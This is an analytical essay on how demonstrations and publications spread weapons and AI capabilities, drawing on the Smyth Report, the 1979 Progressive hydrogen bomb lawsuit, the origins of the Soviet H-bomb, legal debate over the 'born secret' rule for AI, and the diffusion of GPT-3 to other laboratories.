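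Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, traces how the security rules changed the chapter on the laboratory that designed the weapon. The chapter kept the basic nuclear physics but lost the design work, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves cut these because he reasoned that the average scientist could not do such work without materials he had no way of getting. Smyth admitted he wasn't sure how to apply this criterion. Groves also wanted the text to name more people, because he worried that scientists who felt cheated of credit would claim it after the war and give away secrets in doing so. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, sent back a list of corrections, nearly all of them to passages that the security rules removed anyway.

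The British were reluctant to release the report, and some people argued that it would help the Soviet Union too much. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote that Groves's decision in favour of release had influenced him greatly (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). President Truman made the final choice, and the report came out on 12 August. The first printing was small, but Princeton University Press published 60,000 copies in September. That edition sold out on the day of publication, according to Graham's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (2025).

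A little evidence suggests that Groves's boundary worked. After the war the Soviet physicist Yakov Terletsky, who was working for Soviet intelligence, questioned Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised the Manhattan Project. Bohr told him little beyond what was in the published report, and FAS cites Terletsky's annoyed account of how carefully Bohr kept to the open literature. Nunn May decided to stop meeting his Soviet contacts, partly because the official release had made secret meetings seem inappropriate. But the boundary did not stay fixed for long. Scientists wanted more freedom, contractors wanted their wartime reports declassified, and according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Department of Energy history, Groves asked Tolman in early November to draft a broader policy.

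### Did the report show the way?

One of the earliest careful objections appears in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a study of atomic strategy by Yale University's Institute of International Studies that circulated as a restricted draft in February 1946. Bernard Brodie, a specialist in military strategy, edited it and wrote the chapter on the weapon. He started from what he called an axiom of the armed services, that the only real way to keep a device secret is to keep its existence secret. By that standard, the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 gave away the essential secret.

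But scientists close to the project had told the public that the Smyth Report gave away much more, including substantially everything they had known at the end of 1942. According to Brodie, a reader could learn that the Americans had pursued five processes for making the explosive material and that all five had succeeded, one of them only on a pilot scale. A careful reader could probably also tell which process was the least troublesome and gave the best yield. Another country could then put all its effort into that one.

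In the simple model, four of the five methods were dead ends. In reality all five worked, so a government that knew only that a bomb was possible might have chosen any of them and eventually succeeded. The Smyth Report removed the fear of a dead end and saved money and scarce talent. The Americans had funded several routes at once to be sure that one would be ready in time, and Ord estimates that one of their two types of bomb cost about three times as much as the other. A saving on that scale could affect whether a poor country recovering from a war started a bomb program at all.

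Groves was less worried. According to Wellerstein, he cared about the details and thought newspaper readers could easily piece together the big picture anyway, including which methods had worked and roughly how. His critics answered that the big picture was a road map, and that anybody who followed it would discover the details. One critic, the physicist Leo Szilard, had campaigned for secrecy since before the war, but Wellerstein thinks he used the issue mainly to attack Groves.

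The Farm Hall recordings partly support Groves, because the experts needed only one evening's news to list the right methods. But they also listed a wrong one, and when one of the internees bet on a method that the Americans had used, Heisenberg objected that no such apparatus had ever separated isotopes, an argument that a copy of the Smyth Report would have settled. Groves's own office also had some say in what the newspapers printed, since it had hired a *New York Times* reporter, William Laurence, to write stories for other papers to use.

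Graham makes almost the opposite criticism, calling the report an intelligence operation meant to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. She argues that the physics was relatively simple, and that Smyth left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which were the truly difficult parts. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who studies nuclear policy, replied in a letter to the same magazine that the report was accurate, and that other countries found it useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Wellerstein attributes the emphasis on physics to the security rules and to physicists' natural belief that physics was central. Brodie and Graham can both be largely right, because Groves and Smyth released direction knowledge and withheld method knowledge.

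Some outsiders began filling in the details almost at once. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar but not on the bomb, held seminars on the science behind the report and submitted a book-length manuscript in 1946. Security concerns delayed its publication until 1948, and the group agreed to cut its discussion of one of the project's most sensitive secrets, an idea that Smyth had left out. Mark Goodman, whose father was the youngest member, told the story in another letter replying to Graham. It isn't clear from his letter how the group got the idea, but the story suggests that able people could reconstruct on paper a good part of what the censors had removed. American officials tested this more formally in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s.

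### The sentence that disappeared

In the Army's first edition, Smyth described the reactors at Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium. He explained that some products of the reaction could hamper it, and that an unforeseen effect of this kind had very nearly kept the reactors from operating. Groves considered this a borderline secret before he let it through. The Princeton edition omits the sentence, evidently because someone reconsidered.

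A Russian translation appeared in 1946. According to Wellerstein, its publishers gave the Princeton edition as their main source, yet the translation includes, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report in great detail. He thought the Americans should assume that the Soviets had noticed anything the Americans had hoped they would miss.

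Ord goes further, saying that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and that the discrepancy alerted them to the importance of the effect. This would be a clear example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But a translator with several editions could have copied the sentence without wondering why Princeton had left it out, since the British government's 1945 edition kept it and the US Government Printing Office was still printing it in 1947. The Russian text shows that somebody compared the editions carefully, but not that anyone learned anything from the deletion.

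It is also unclear how much the sentence revealed. In 1962 Smyth still listed the cause of the effect among the major secrets that his report had not disclosed. A Soviet engineer who read the sentence would have learned that a serious obstacle lay ahead and that the Americans had got past it, but not what the obstacle was. Knowing that this single step was feasible might have kept the engineer from panicking when a reactor behaved unexpectedly, and perhaps prompted a search for the cause in advance, unless Soviet agents had already supplied the answer.

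### What the spies supplied

Espionage makes the Soviet Union a poor test of how much Hiroshima or the Smyth Report helped other countries build a bomb. According to von Hippel, two spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet designers tested that design before any of their own because they feared execution if the first test failed. The first Soviet bomb therefore shows what a follower can do when it knows the method. According to FAS, Kapitsa seems to have criticised the project in a November 1945 letter to Stalin for slavishly following Western ideas instead of developing Soviet ones.

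Some of what the spies sent worked more like a demonstration. Soviet physicists had concluded that a reactor could not run on ordinary, unenriched uranium. In 1943, Ord writes, their agents reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors of exactly that kind. The physicists returned to the problem and almost immediately found the arrangement that made it possible. The reports gave them direction knowledge, and they worked out the rest themselves. This is good evidence that learning what a competitor is working on can correct a mistaken belief that something is impossible, at least among people already capable of finding the answer.

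FAS cites estimates that Western spies together saved the Soviet bomb program about two years. These estimates are uncertain, partly because retired intelligence officers have reasons to exaggerate. In 1994 Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster, claimed in a memoir that Oppenheimer, Szilard and the physicist Enrico Fermi had knowingly helped plant agents in their laboratories. FAS found the charge wholly unsubstantiated, and Russia's own Foreign Intelligence Service rejected it.

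The Soviet Union also had less to gain from the Smyth Report because of its spies. Ord thinks the report would have greatly helped other countries' programmes, but for the Soviet one it mainly confirmed espionage reports that were sometimes unreliable. It may have reached more Soviet engineers than stolen documents could, because intelligence officers have to restrict who sees those, while a project can give a published book to everyone who needs it. The Russian translation circulated widely.

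Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how much other countries owed to American publications or to spying, but he wrote that probably neither was of major significance compared with the knowledge of basic principles and "the certainty that success could be achieved." In support, he noted that the Soviet Union had also built a hydrogen bomb very quickly, although the United States had released nothing official about it.

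Smyth's ranking is the most authoritative statement of something like the strong claim, but there are reasons to discount it. He was defending a report that bore his name, and the ranking clears it of blame. He also grouped certainty with basic principles, which can't explain why some countries built a bomb and others did not, because scientists in every industrial country had known them since 1940. The two-year estimate is hard to reconcile with his view. If the Soviet Union took four years with the spies' help and would have taken six without it, espionage cut the time by a third. Certainty may have cut it by more, but showing that would require an estimate of how long the Soviet project would have taken if the Americans had never used the bomb, and Smyth offered none.

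### Groves's grandchildren

In December 1945 Groves told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for his generation's grandchildren, not his own generation. Brodie and colleagues took him to mean that other countries would need many years to catch up. When someone told him that the project's scientists disagreed almost unanimously, he said that they didn't understand the problem. He insisted that the remaining difficulties were in engineering and that the Soviet Union lacked the engineers and industrial laboratories. Walter Baker, a vice-president of General Electric, went further and said that no other nation had the wealth, materials and industry to make the bomb. Brodie forecast that powers other than Britain and Canada would be producing bombs in quantity within five to ten years, whatever the United States did with its remaining secrets.

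The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Without the two years that espionage may have saved, the test would have come in about 1951. Allowing another year for the captured German uranium would make it 1952, although the two savings may overlap. Both dates are at the early end of Brodie's range, which was for production in quantity rather than a single test, and both are still much sooner than Groves's forecast of a generation.

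Groves was nevertheless right that the main obstacle left for other countries was industry and know-how. Hogness, who opposed secrecy, agreed, and thought that giving them all the basic science might not bring their first bomb forward by a single day. The two men disagreed about how quickly a determined government could overcome that obstacle. Hogness expected that if the Americans withheld the science, other countries would set up their own research programmes, perhaps large enough to overtake the United States within a few years.

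By 1962 Smyth thought it hardly mattered whether continued secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two. Such a delay looked more valuable in 1945, because the American government still hoped to negotiate international control of the bomb before any other country had one. Brodie doubted that extra time would help, because he saw little reason for the Soviet Union to accept controls until it could build its own bombs.

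## Did suppressing the hydrogen bomb article protect anything?

In 1945, the proof that an atomic bomb worked and the Smyth Report came out six days apart. With the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that uses nuclear fusion as well as fission, the proof and the explanation came 27 years apart. The United States tested the first one in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, had warned that the government probably couldn't hide such a large explosion, and the Associated Press reported it on 7 November (Wellerstein, 2012, *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*). But the idea that made the bomb work stayed officially secret until 1979, when *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, prepared to publish an article explaining it.

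By 1979, five countries had hydrogen bombs and everyone knew that such bombs existed. The government could no longer hide that a hydrogen bomb was possible, only which approach worked and how to carry it out. This makes the case a good test of how much secrecy about method is worth. If other countries were held back by not knowing the idea, some of them should have moved ahead once it was in print.

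### The one remaining secret

Howard Morland, who wrote the article, was a freelance journalist and Vietnam veteran with an undergraduate degree in economics. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* traces the project to a 1976 book by Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. York criticised the secrecy around the hydrogen bomb, but wrote that "one truly central technical fact" was still secret and that he would leave it out. Morland set out to find it because he thought secrecy led citizens to leave nuclear weapons to the experts, and he hoped to rouse opposition by breaking it. He spent two years reading public sources, talking to former laboratory employees and trying out ideas on physicists who had no access to secrets. York hadn't disclosed the missing fact, but he had told Morland that it was the only one left to find.

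On 27 February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren set out this sequence in his ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979).

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act treats data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as restricted from the moment anyone creates them, unless the government has declassified them, whereas other information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that it covers even someone who works the information out without seeing any classified source. The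 Act forbids sharing such data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court to stop anyone who is about to do so.

Warren issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March. At a hearing on 26 March he offered both sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, and said he would grant a longer injunction if either refused. He signed the findings supporting the injunction on 28 March. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

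### What the two sides argued

The government's main argument was that the article would shorten the time other countries needed to develop a hydrogen bomb after their first atomic bomb. In May 1979 *The Progressive* printed excerpts from both sides' sworn statements as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. According to one government statement, the countries with hydrogen bombs had taken between two and nine years to do this. Government witnesses accepted that some of the article's contents were already public, but one wrote that earlier publications had mixed correct hints with incorrect ones, and that readers could learn from the article which were correct.

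Warren largely agreed. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs but never correctly described the one the Americans used. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys." This is the five-method case in the simple model, with feasibility already known. Warren also pointed out that only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first test. He took this as a sign that the information was hard to get, though it could equally mean that few countries wanted the bomb or could afford it.

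The defence replied that Morland had put the article together from public sources and that any country able to build the weapon could work out the idea for itself. One defence witness thought a competent group of physicists would do so "not within years, but within hours". Another argued that people who work with classified material are poor judges of what outsiders can deduce, because they already know the answer. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, added that the country's security lay in informed public debate. Warren couldn't see why the public needed technical details for that debate.

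Judge Robert Warren decided by comparing the harm that each possible mistake could do. Wrongly stopping The Progressive from publishing would seriously damage freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it to publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He did not estimate how much publication would raise the risk of such a war. Without that estimate, the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything remotely connected to the bomb.

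### The letters between Bethe and Kidder

Two of the expert witnesses, Bethe and Ray Kidder, continued their argument by letter. Bethe had supported the government, and Warren quoted his statement at length. Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore and the defence's best-known witness, believed that Bethe had signed it without seeing all the relevant evidence. They exchanged ten letters from April 1979 until about the end of July. Morland (2002) published the letters in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* after the government had declassified three of them.

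Bethe's concern was countries such as South Africa and Argentina. He thought their scientists were competent but perhaps "not be quite good enough to get the main idea on their own." This puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. He offered France as evidence that secrecy worked, because French scientists were plainly able and wanted a hydrogen bomb, yet took ten years to get from an atomic bomb to one. (France's first atomic test was actually in 1960, so the gap was about eight and a half years.)

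Kidder thought that any country able to use the idea could find it without the article. Only a country that could already build an atomic bomb could use it, and such a country would have good physicists and could set up a group to search the published literature systematically. He put the chance that this group would miss the relevant articles, or fail to draw the right conclusion from them, at nil. A Livermore classification officer had reported in 1977 that researchers in Germany, and probably in Japan and Canada, knew of the idea from civilian work on fusion energy. Kidder replied that France's delay in developing a hydrogen bomb might have had technological or political causes, and that the French hadn't had the benefit of the articles published in the 1970s.

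Wellerstein's account of the French programme gives Kidder some support. After China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, President de Gaulle asked an administrator whether France would be the only one of the five nuclear powers not to develop one. France tested one the following year. It had known since 1952 that the bomb was possible, so the Chinese test can't have added much to that knowledge, but the test seems to have made the French government more impatient.

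Bethe agreed that only countries able to build an atomic bomb mattered, but he now argued from motive instead of ability. He wrote that a government that had decided against nuclear weapons might change its mind if it concluded that hydrogen bombs were feasible "for them." A country can know that a rival has done something and still doubt that it could do the same. Kidder answered that a hydrogen bomb would require a series of nuclear tests, which might bring sanctions or even military attack. Governments would give those risks much more weight than a magazine article whose accuracy they couldn't be sure of.

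Kidder also argued that the lawsuit had done some of the harm the government feared. Officials had confirmed under oath that the article was largely right, and the world now knew that someone with only an economics degree had found the secret. That was "ample encouragement" for other countries to look for it. Bethe conceded that the publicity was an incentive even if the article never appeared, but asked whether the government should allow any major military secret to be published for fear of drawing attention to it. Kidder replied that a government likely to lose its case would do better to let the article appear without comment.

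In his last note, Bethe wrote that Kidder was right about two of the published articles they had discussed, but not about France. Kidder took this as an admission that the idea had already been public. Bethe may have meant that, but his note is only a few lines long, and Kidder had just made a fairly narrow claim about those two articles.

### How the case collapsed

The injunction set off further disclosures. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying published sources that revealed the idea. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, he classified his written response, and the defendants weren't allowed to read it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the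 secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper published. The government also released classified material by accident during the case.

The government then dropped the case, and the appeals court cancelled the injunction. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Wellerstein thinks the government backed down because it might have lost, which left the "born secret" rule in place without a higher court ruling on it. The lawsuit delayed the article for about six months. In that time, it led to at least one other published account of the idea and a list of sources for checking it.

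### Did any country use the article?

Warren had found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by speeding up other countries' programmes. There is no public evidence that publication had this effect. According to Wellerstein, no country that lacked hydrogen bombs in 1979 developed them during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. India claimed a hydrogen bomb test in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, long after drawings of the idea had become common.

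A country that had learned something from the article would have no reason to admit it. But no new country acquired the hydrogen bomb between the French test of 1968 and the article's publication in 1979, while the idea was still secret. About the same number acquired it in the period after publication, and there were few candidates in either period. Ignorance of the idea was therefore probably not the main thing holding countries back, though the article could still have saved one of them a year.

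Wellerstein concludes that the main obstacles to building a hydrogen bomb were materials, know-how, experience with atomic bombs, skilled people and an extensive nuclear industry. On this account, knowing the method didn't help followers much, as the strong claim predicts, but knowing that the bomb worked didn't help them much either. Most governments had known that since 1952 and didn't build one.

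Wellerstein also describes how the secret lost its importance. In the 1950s and 1960s it was the standard example of information too dangerous to publish. Even in 1974, after the *New York Times* had won the right to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, one of its executives told Congress that he did not object to a law against publishing the design of a hydrogen bomb. Five years later, Morland explained the idea at a press conference and the reporters were bored. Without the mystery, the hydrogen bomb was one more type of nuclear weapon. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government worried more about crude atomic bombs that terrorists might build, and information about the simpler technology of the 1940s began to look more dangerous. How much a secret is worth protecting therefore depends partly on who is likely to use it.

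Experts could still misjudge what was secret long afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Twenty Years After* (1999) describes how Sam Cohen, a former weapon designer, accused a congressional committee of giving Pakistan and India a useful blueprint by printing a drawing of an American warhead. He didn't know that a news magazine had published the same drawing four years earlier. The drawing seemed to contain little more than Morland's article, and it repeated at least one of his mistakes. The federation had no particular stake in defending Morland, since it had opposed publication in 1979 and tried to arrange a compromise.

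### Did the first test give the idea away?

The secret may have escaped long before Morland looked for it. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), republished by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 2025, argues that the first American test both spurred other countries and gave them the information they needed. If so, the 1952 explosion showed that a hydrogen bomb was possible and also leaked direction knowledge.

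Their argument starts from the failure of the original American approach. President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and within months new calculations showed that the approach wouldn't succeed. Bethe was pleased. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that he had joined the work that summer mainly hoping to show that such a weapon was impossible, which he considered the greatest security the country could have. Convincing proof of impossibility would have given other countries a reason to stop, the reverse of a demonstration's effect. But in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the idea that worked, and Bethe then wanted the United States to have the weapon first.

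Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, left in 1946 and so could have passed on only the earlier work. In 1952 Bethe wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a course similar to the American one. Yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the same idea in November 1955. Hirsch and Mathews think its scientists may have learned the idea by studying the American test. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he would expect this to take about three years. He also said British scientists had told him they got the idea by studying the 1955 Soviet test, with American help. Some American advisers had feared beforehand that the American test would help the Soviet programme. Vannevar Bush wanted to postpone it, partly for this reason and partly because he hoped both sides would agree not to test.

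The British example is the best evidence that a test can reveal more than feasibility, although it rests on Bethe's recollection. The Soviet example is much weaker. Hirsch and Mathews themselves say that nobody knows whether Soviet scientists used the information. The Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?* (2009) reports a discussion in which David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, rejected the suggestion that they had learned the idea from the 1952 test and found independent invention persuasive. Mark Kramer, another Cold War historian, also leaned towards independent invention, but thought that studying the American test of March 1954 might have helped the Soviet scientists.

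Wellerstein and Geist (2017) go further in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, arguing from declassified Soviet documents that the idea grew out of the Soviet Union's own work on an earlier fusion weapon, tested in August 1953. An early version of the idea appears in a memo of January 1954. Soviet scientists remained unsure whether American bombs used the same principle even after they had built their own, which would be odd if they had copied it. The dates also count against Hirsch and Mathews. Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) described their report on the American tests of 1954 as the first systematic Soviet study of American bombs. Soviet scientists may have made less systematic attempts earlier, but those would have had to be good enough to reveal the idea.

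How the Soviets made their breakthrough is still unsettled. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, a Scientific American article by a biographer of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, compares three explanations. The biographer favours the first, that Sakharov reached the idea independently. No documentary evidence supports the second, that another spy supplied a hint in 1954. The third comes from German Goncharov, a veteran of the Soviet programme. Fuchs had sent a relevant clue in 1948, but its Soviet readers missed its significance. Goncharov thinks they went back to it after the American test of March 1954, which was about 40 times as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953.

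Goncharov's explanation depends on Soviet scientists inferring from the size of the American explosion that a much better method existed. They would not have learned what the method was, but they would have had a reason to reconsider a clue they already had. However, the biographer found no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project noticed the gap in 1954.

The other half of Hirsch and Mathews's argument, that the test spurred others on, has more support among historians. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist and friend of Sakharov's, suggested at the 2009 meeting that knowing the other side had the answer may have been enough of a stimulus, and Holloway agreed. York thought the Soviet bomb would probably have come "very much later" without the American test. It is hard to say how much later, because the Soviet Union had been working on hydrogen bombs since the 1940s and would have had a powerful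 fusion weapon in 1953 either way. By early 1954, though, its existing designs were reaching their limits. A team in that position gains most from being sure that an answer exists, as do the teams in the simple model after years of failure.

### Could an AI model be "born secret"?

The "born secret" rule is still law, and Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton, ask whether it could apply to AI. Morland pieced together scattered public facts by hand, and a language model can do the same quickly. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model gave someone instructions for building a nuclear weapon, its developer might be passing on restricted data, even if every fact came from a public source.

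They distinguish between two kinds of release. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter what users see, so the rule might apply only to the model's answers. When a developer releases the weights, nobody can reliably filter the answers or recall the model. The weights might then be restricted data as soon as training put the information into them.

The developer would also need reason to believe that the information could harm the United States. Warren inferred this from the danger of the article. Zhang and Henderson think a court could do the same for AI, particularly when a company has publicly warned that its models may soon pose nuclear or other weapons risks. But Warren's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the government has never tested the rule on appeal.

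The federal rule may also override state laws on the same subject. Zhang and Henderson's example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made AI developers liable for some mass-casualty harms, including those involving nuclear weapons. They want the federal government to tell developers when a model becomes a concern and how to test for it. But they doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and they suggest putting more effort into controls further downstream. Kidder made a similar suggestion in 1979. He believed that access to nuclear material was the only real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the illusion of secrecy distracted governments from controlling that material.

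## What did GPT-3 tell other laboratories?

With GPT-3, the explanation came before the demonstration, the reverse of the order with both bombs. OpenAI published a detailed technical paper on 28 May 2020, but most people first saw what the model could do in July, when early customers began posting examples. Because of this seven-week gap, we can ask, at least roughly, whether other laboratories reacted to the information or to the demonstration.

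### What OpenAI published and what it kept

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a version with 175 billion parameters, or weights, ten times as many as any earlier model that used its whole network for every word. GPT-3 could attempt a task after seeing only a few examples in the request. Given some English words with their French equivalents and then one more English word, it would try to supply the French. On one set of trivia questions, it matched or beat every system that had to answer without looking anything up, including those trained for the test. It struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

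The paper gave readers much more than the news that the approach worked. It lists the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings for eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the full size, and explains how OpenAI filtered the web pages it used for training. OpenAI kept the weights and didn't release the software that split training across many chips. In June it announced a commercial interface that let customers send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and get a reply. On the ladder of disclosure, the paper was a description of the method, and the interface was close to the second rung.

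### Why a familiar method caused surprise

Brown and colleagues described their approach as similar to the one used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, used over 100 times as much compute and was trained on about 50 times as much text, according to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

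Shevlane shows how unusual this was by comparing GPT-3 with QANTA, a prize-winning program from 2014 that answered quiz questions. QANTA did only that task, and its designers gave it a special procedure for arranging the words of a sentence into a tree. They also chose their data so that every correct answer in the test had appeared at least six times in training. GPT-3 had no such help and learned from a dataset more than 20,000 times as large. Its makers then tried it on dozens of tasks.

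People disagreed about how surprising the result was. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that researchers widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do" before GPT-3. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told Ben Cottier that she found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Another researcher told Cottier that several groups had been training larger models every few months and getting better results, but that not everyone had seen that scale was the main ingredient.

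These accounts are compatible. Nobody seriously doubted that a company with enough money could build a model with 175 billion parameters. The doubt was whether the result would be useful enough to justify the cost, which Cottier puts at about $12 million for the final training run alone. In the simple model, rivals learned less from GPT-3 about p, the chance that the thing could be done at all, than about V, what it would be worth, so "it was possible" is a slightly misleading summary of what they learned.

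### EleutherAI's case for releasing a copy

EleutherAI's founders were among those who reacted to GPT-3. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own history, dates the group's start to July 2020. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, Leahy recalls that it began as a bit of a joke among friends who were talking about GPT-3 and thought it would be fun to build their own.

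Critics raised safety concerns, and EleutherAI answered them in *Why Release a Large Language Model* with three reasons for release. First, safety researchers needed the model itself because they couldn't study its inner workings through an interface. Second, some abilities showed up only in large models. Third, GPT-3 had been around for a while without causing a catastrophe, so it was better to start studying models of that size than to wait for dangerous ones.

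EleutherAI's next reason was its claim that the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99% of the damage, since "the only secret" was that such a model was possible. It argued that any organisation with enough money could now build one, and wrote that OpenAI itself estimated its lead at about six months at best. It also reasoned that if volunteers with donated compute could make a copy, just about anyone could. The group assumed that the most dangerous 1% of people and organisations would do more than 99% of the harm, and thought that trying to keep the technology from them was futile.

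Finally, it argued that withholding models wouldn't protect public debate from machine-written propaganda. Troll farms were already cheap, and society had coped with Photoshop by studying doctored images rather than banning the program.

EleutherAI asserted the 99% figure without defining "damage" or showing how it had arrived at the number, and Leahy gave Shevlane a different one, 99.9%. Both figures are best read as "nearly all". Leahy also told Shevlane that the phrase about the only secret came from an old saying about the nuclear bomb.

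Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. EleutherAI named six models to show that well-funded organisations were acquiring the technology. Two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before GPT-3, and the GPT-3 paper lists them among its predecessors. Others were therefore already heading in the same direction, which makes an eventual copy more likely but also means the GPT-3 paper is less to blame for it. Only one of the six, HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, is among the GPT-3-like models that Cottier later counted.

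### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if the 99% is right, it doesn't settle whether to release a copy, because 1% of a very large harm may still be large. The figure also lumps together different kinds of harm. Leahy's main fear was that the paper would speed up the development of more powerful AI, and he told Shevlane that publishing it was "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done". That harm comes through laboratories that can afford to train large models. Spam, fraud and propaganda can come from people who can't afford to, and the weights matter much more to them than the paper.

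EleutherAI's reasons are also in tension. The argument about safety research holds only if researchers without much money can't get a large model unless they are given one, and the argument about damage holds only if bad actors can get one anyway. Both can be true only if the bad actors who matter are rich. That is plausible for a government running a propaganda campaign, but much less so for a fraudster. An OpenAI staff member conceded to Shevlane that an open copy could undercut the company's rules against malicious use, particularly "on the low end of the ethical scale".

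The group's own project tested its claim that anyone could do it. Google lent the volunteers chips, but not enough, and by December 2020 they were ready to give up on a model of GPT-3's size. A cloud-computing company then offered them free use of its hardware, and in February 2022 they released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Meta finished the first successful replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. By comparison, outsiders released open copies of GPT-2 within four to seven months. The news that the model worked was equally public both times, but GPT-3 cost far more to train.

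The argument is stronger in the limited form that EleutherAI practised. It proposed to copy something that already existed, and wrote that it would not release a model of unprecedented size because nobody could know what such a system might do. If several companies already have a technology and have used it without disaster, publishing a somewhat weaker version adds little to what those companies can do. The 99% figure doesn't settle who else would use it.

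### What Cottier studied

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts by Cottier for Rethink Priorities, is the most detailed attempt to find out who followed GPT-3 and why. It was published in late 2022, with a few corrections in early 2023. Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on it. He used public sources to write case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

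Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text one piece at a time, was dense (used its whole network for each prediction), and took at least 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. Seven of the nine cases qualified. The other two, EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model and the Chinese model PanGu-α, were clearly weaker, but he kept them to show what happened to projects that fell short.

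The definition measures effort, so it could include well-funded failures and miss efficient successes. Quality was harder to compare. OPT-175B counts as a replication because it scored within 2% of GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, but in January 2023 Cottier added a note saying it was very likely a significantly worse model overall. If so, it took longer than 23 months for outsiders to be able to download a model as good as GPT-3. Cottier also warned that many of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that many of his conclusions relied more on reasoning and intuition than on hard evidence.

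Gopher, from Google's sister laboratory DeepMind, was the first model to surpass GPT-3. It had 280 billion parameters and finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM.

Cottier's findings about these two laboratories come close to supporting the strong claim. Both already had the engineers, data and compute, but he concluded that they hadn't realised how useful such models were or how predictable the gains from scaling were. He didn't think anything else that OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to them. Smaller players needed much more, above all compute and then expertise. So EleutherAI's sentence about the only secret describes Google's position better than EleutherAI's own.

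### How early was GPT-3?

To judge how much GPT-3 changed, Cottier first asked when people would have expected something like it. He concluded that it came 11 months early, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three estimates:

| Basis | How early GPT-3 was | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| When the average trend in training compute would have reached GPT-3's level | 25 months | 30% |
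| When a model well above that trend would have reached it | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's remark that GPT-3 pushed other laboratories about a year ahead | 12 months | 20% |

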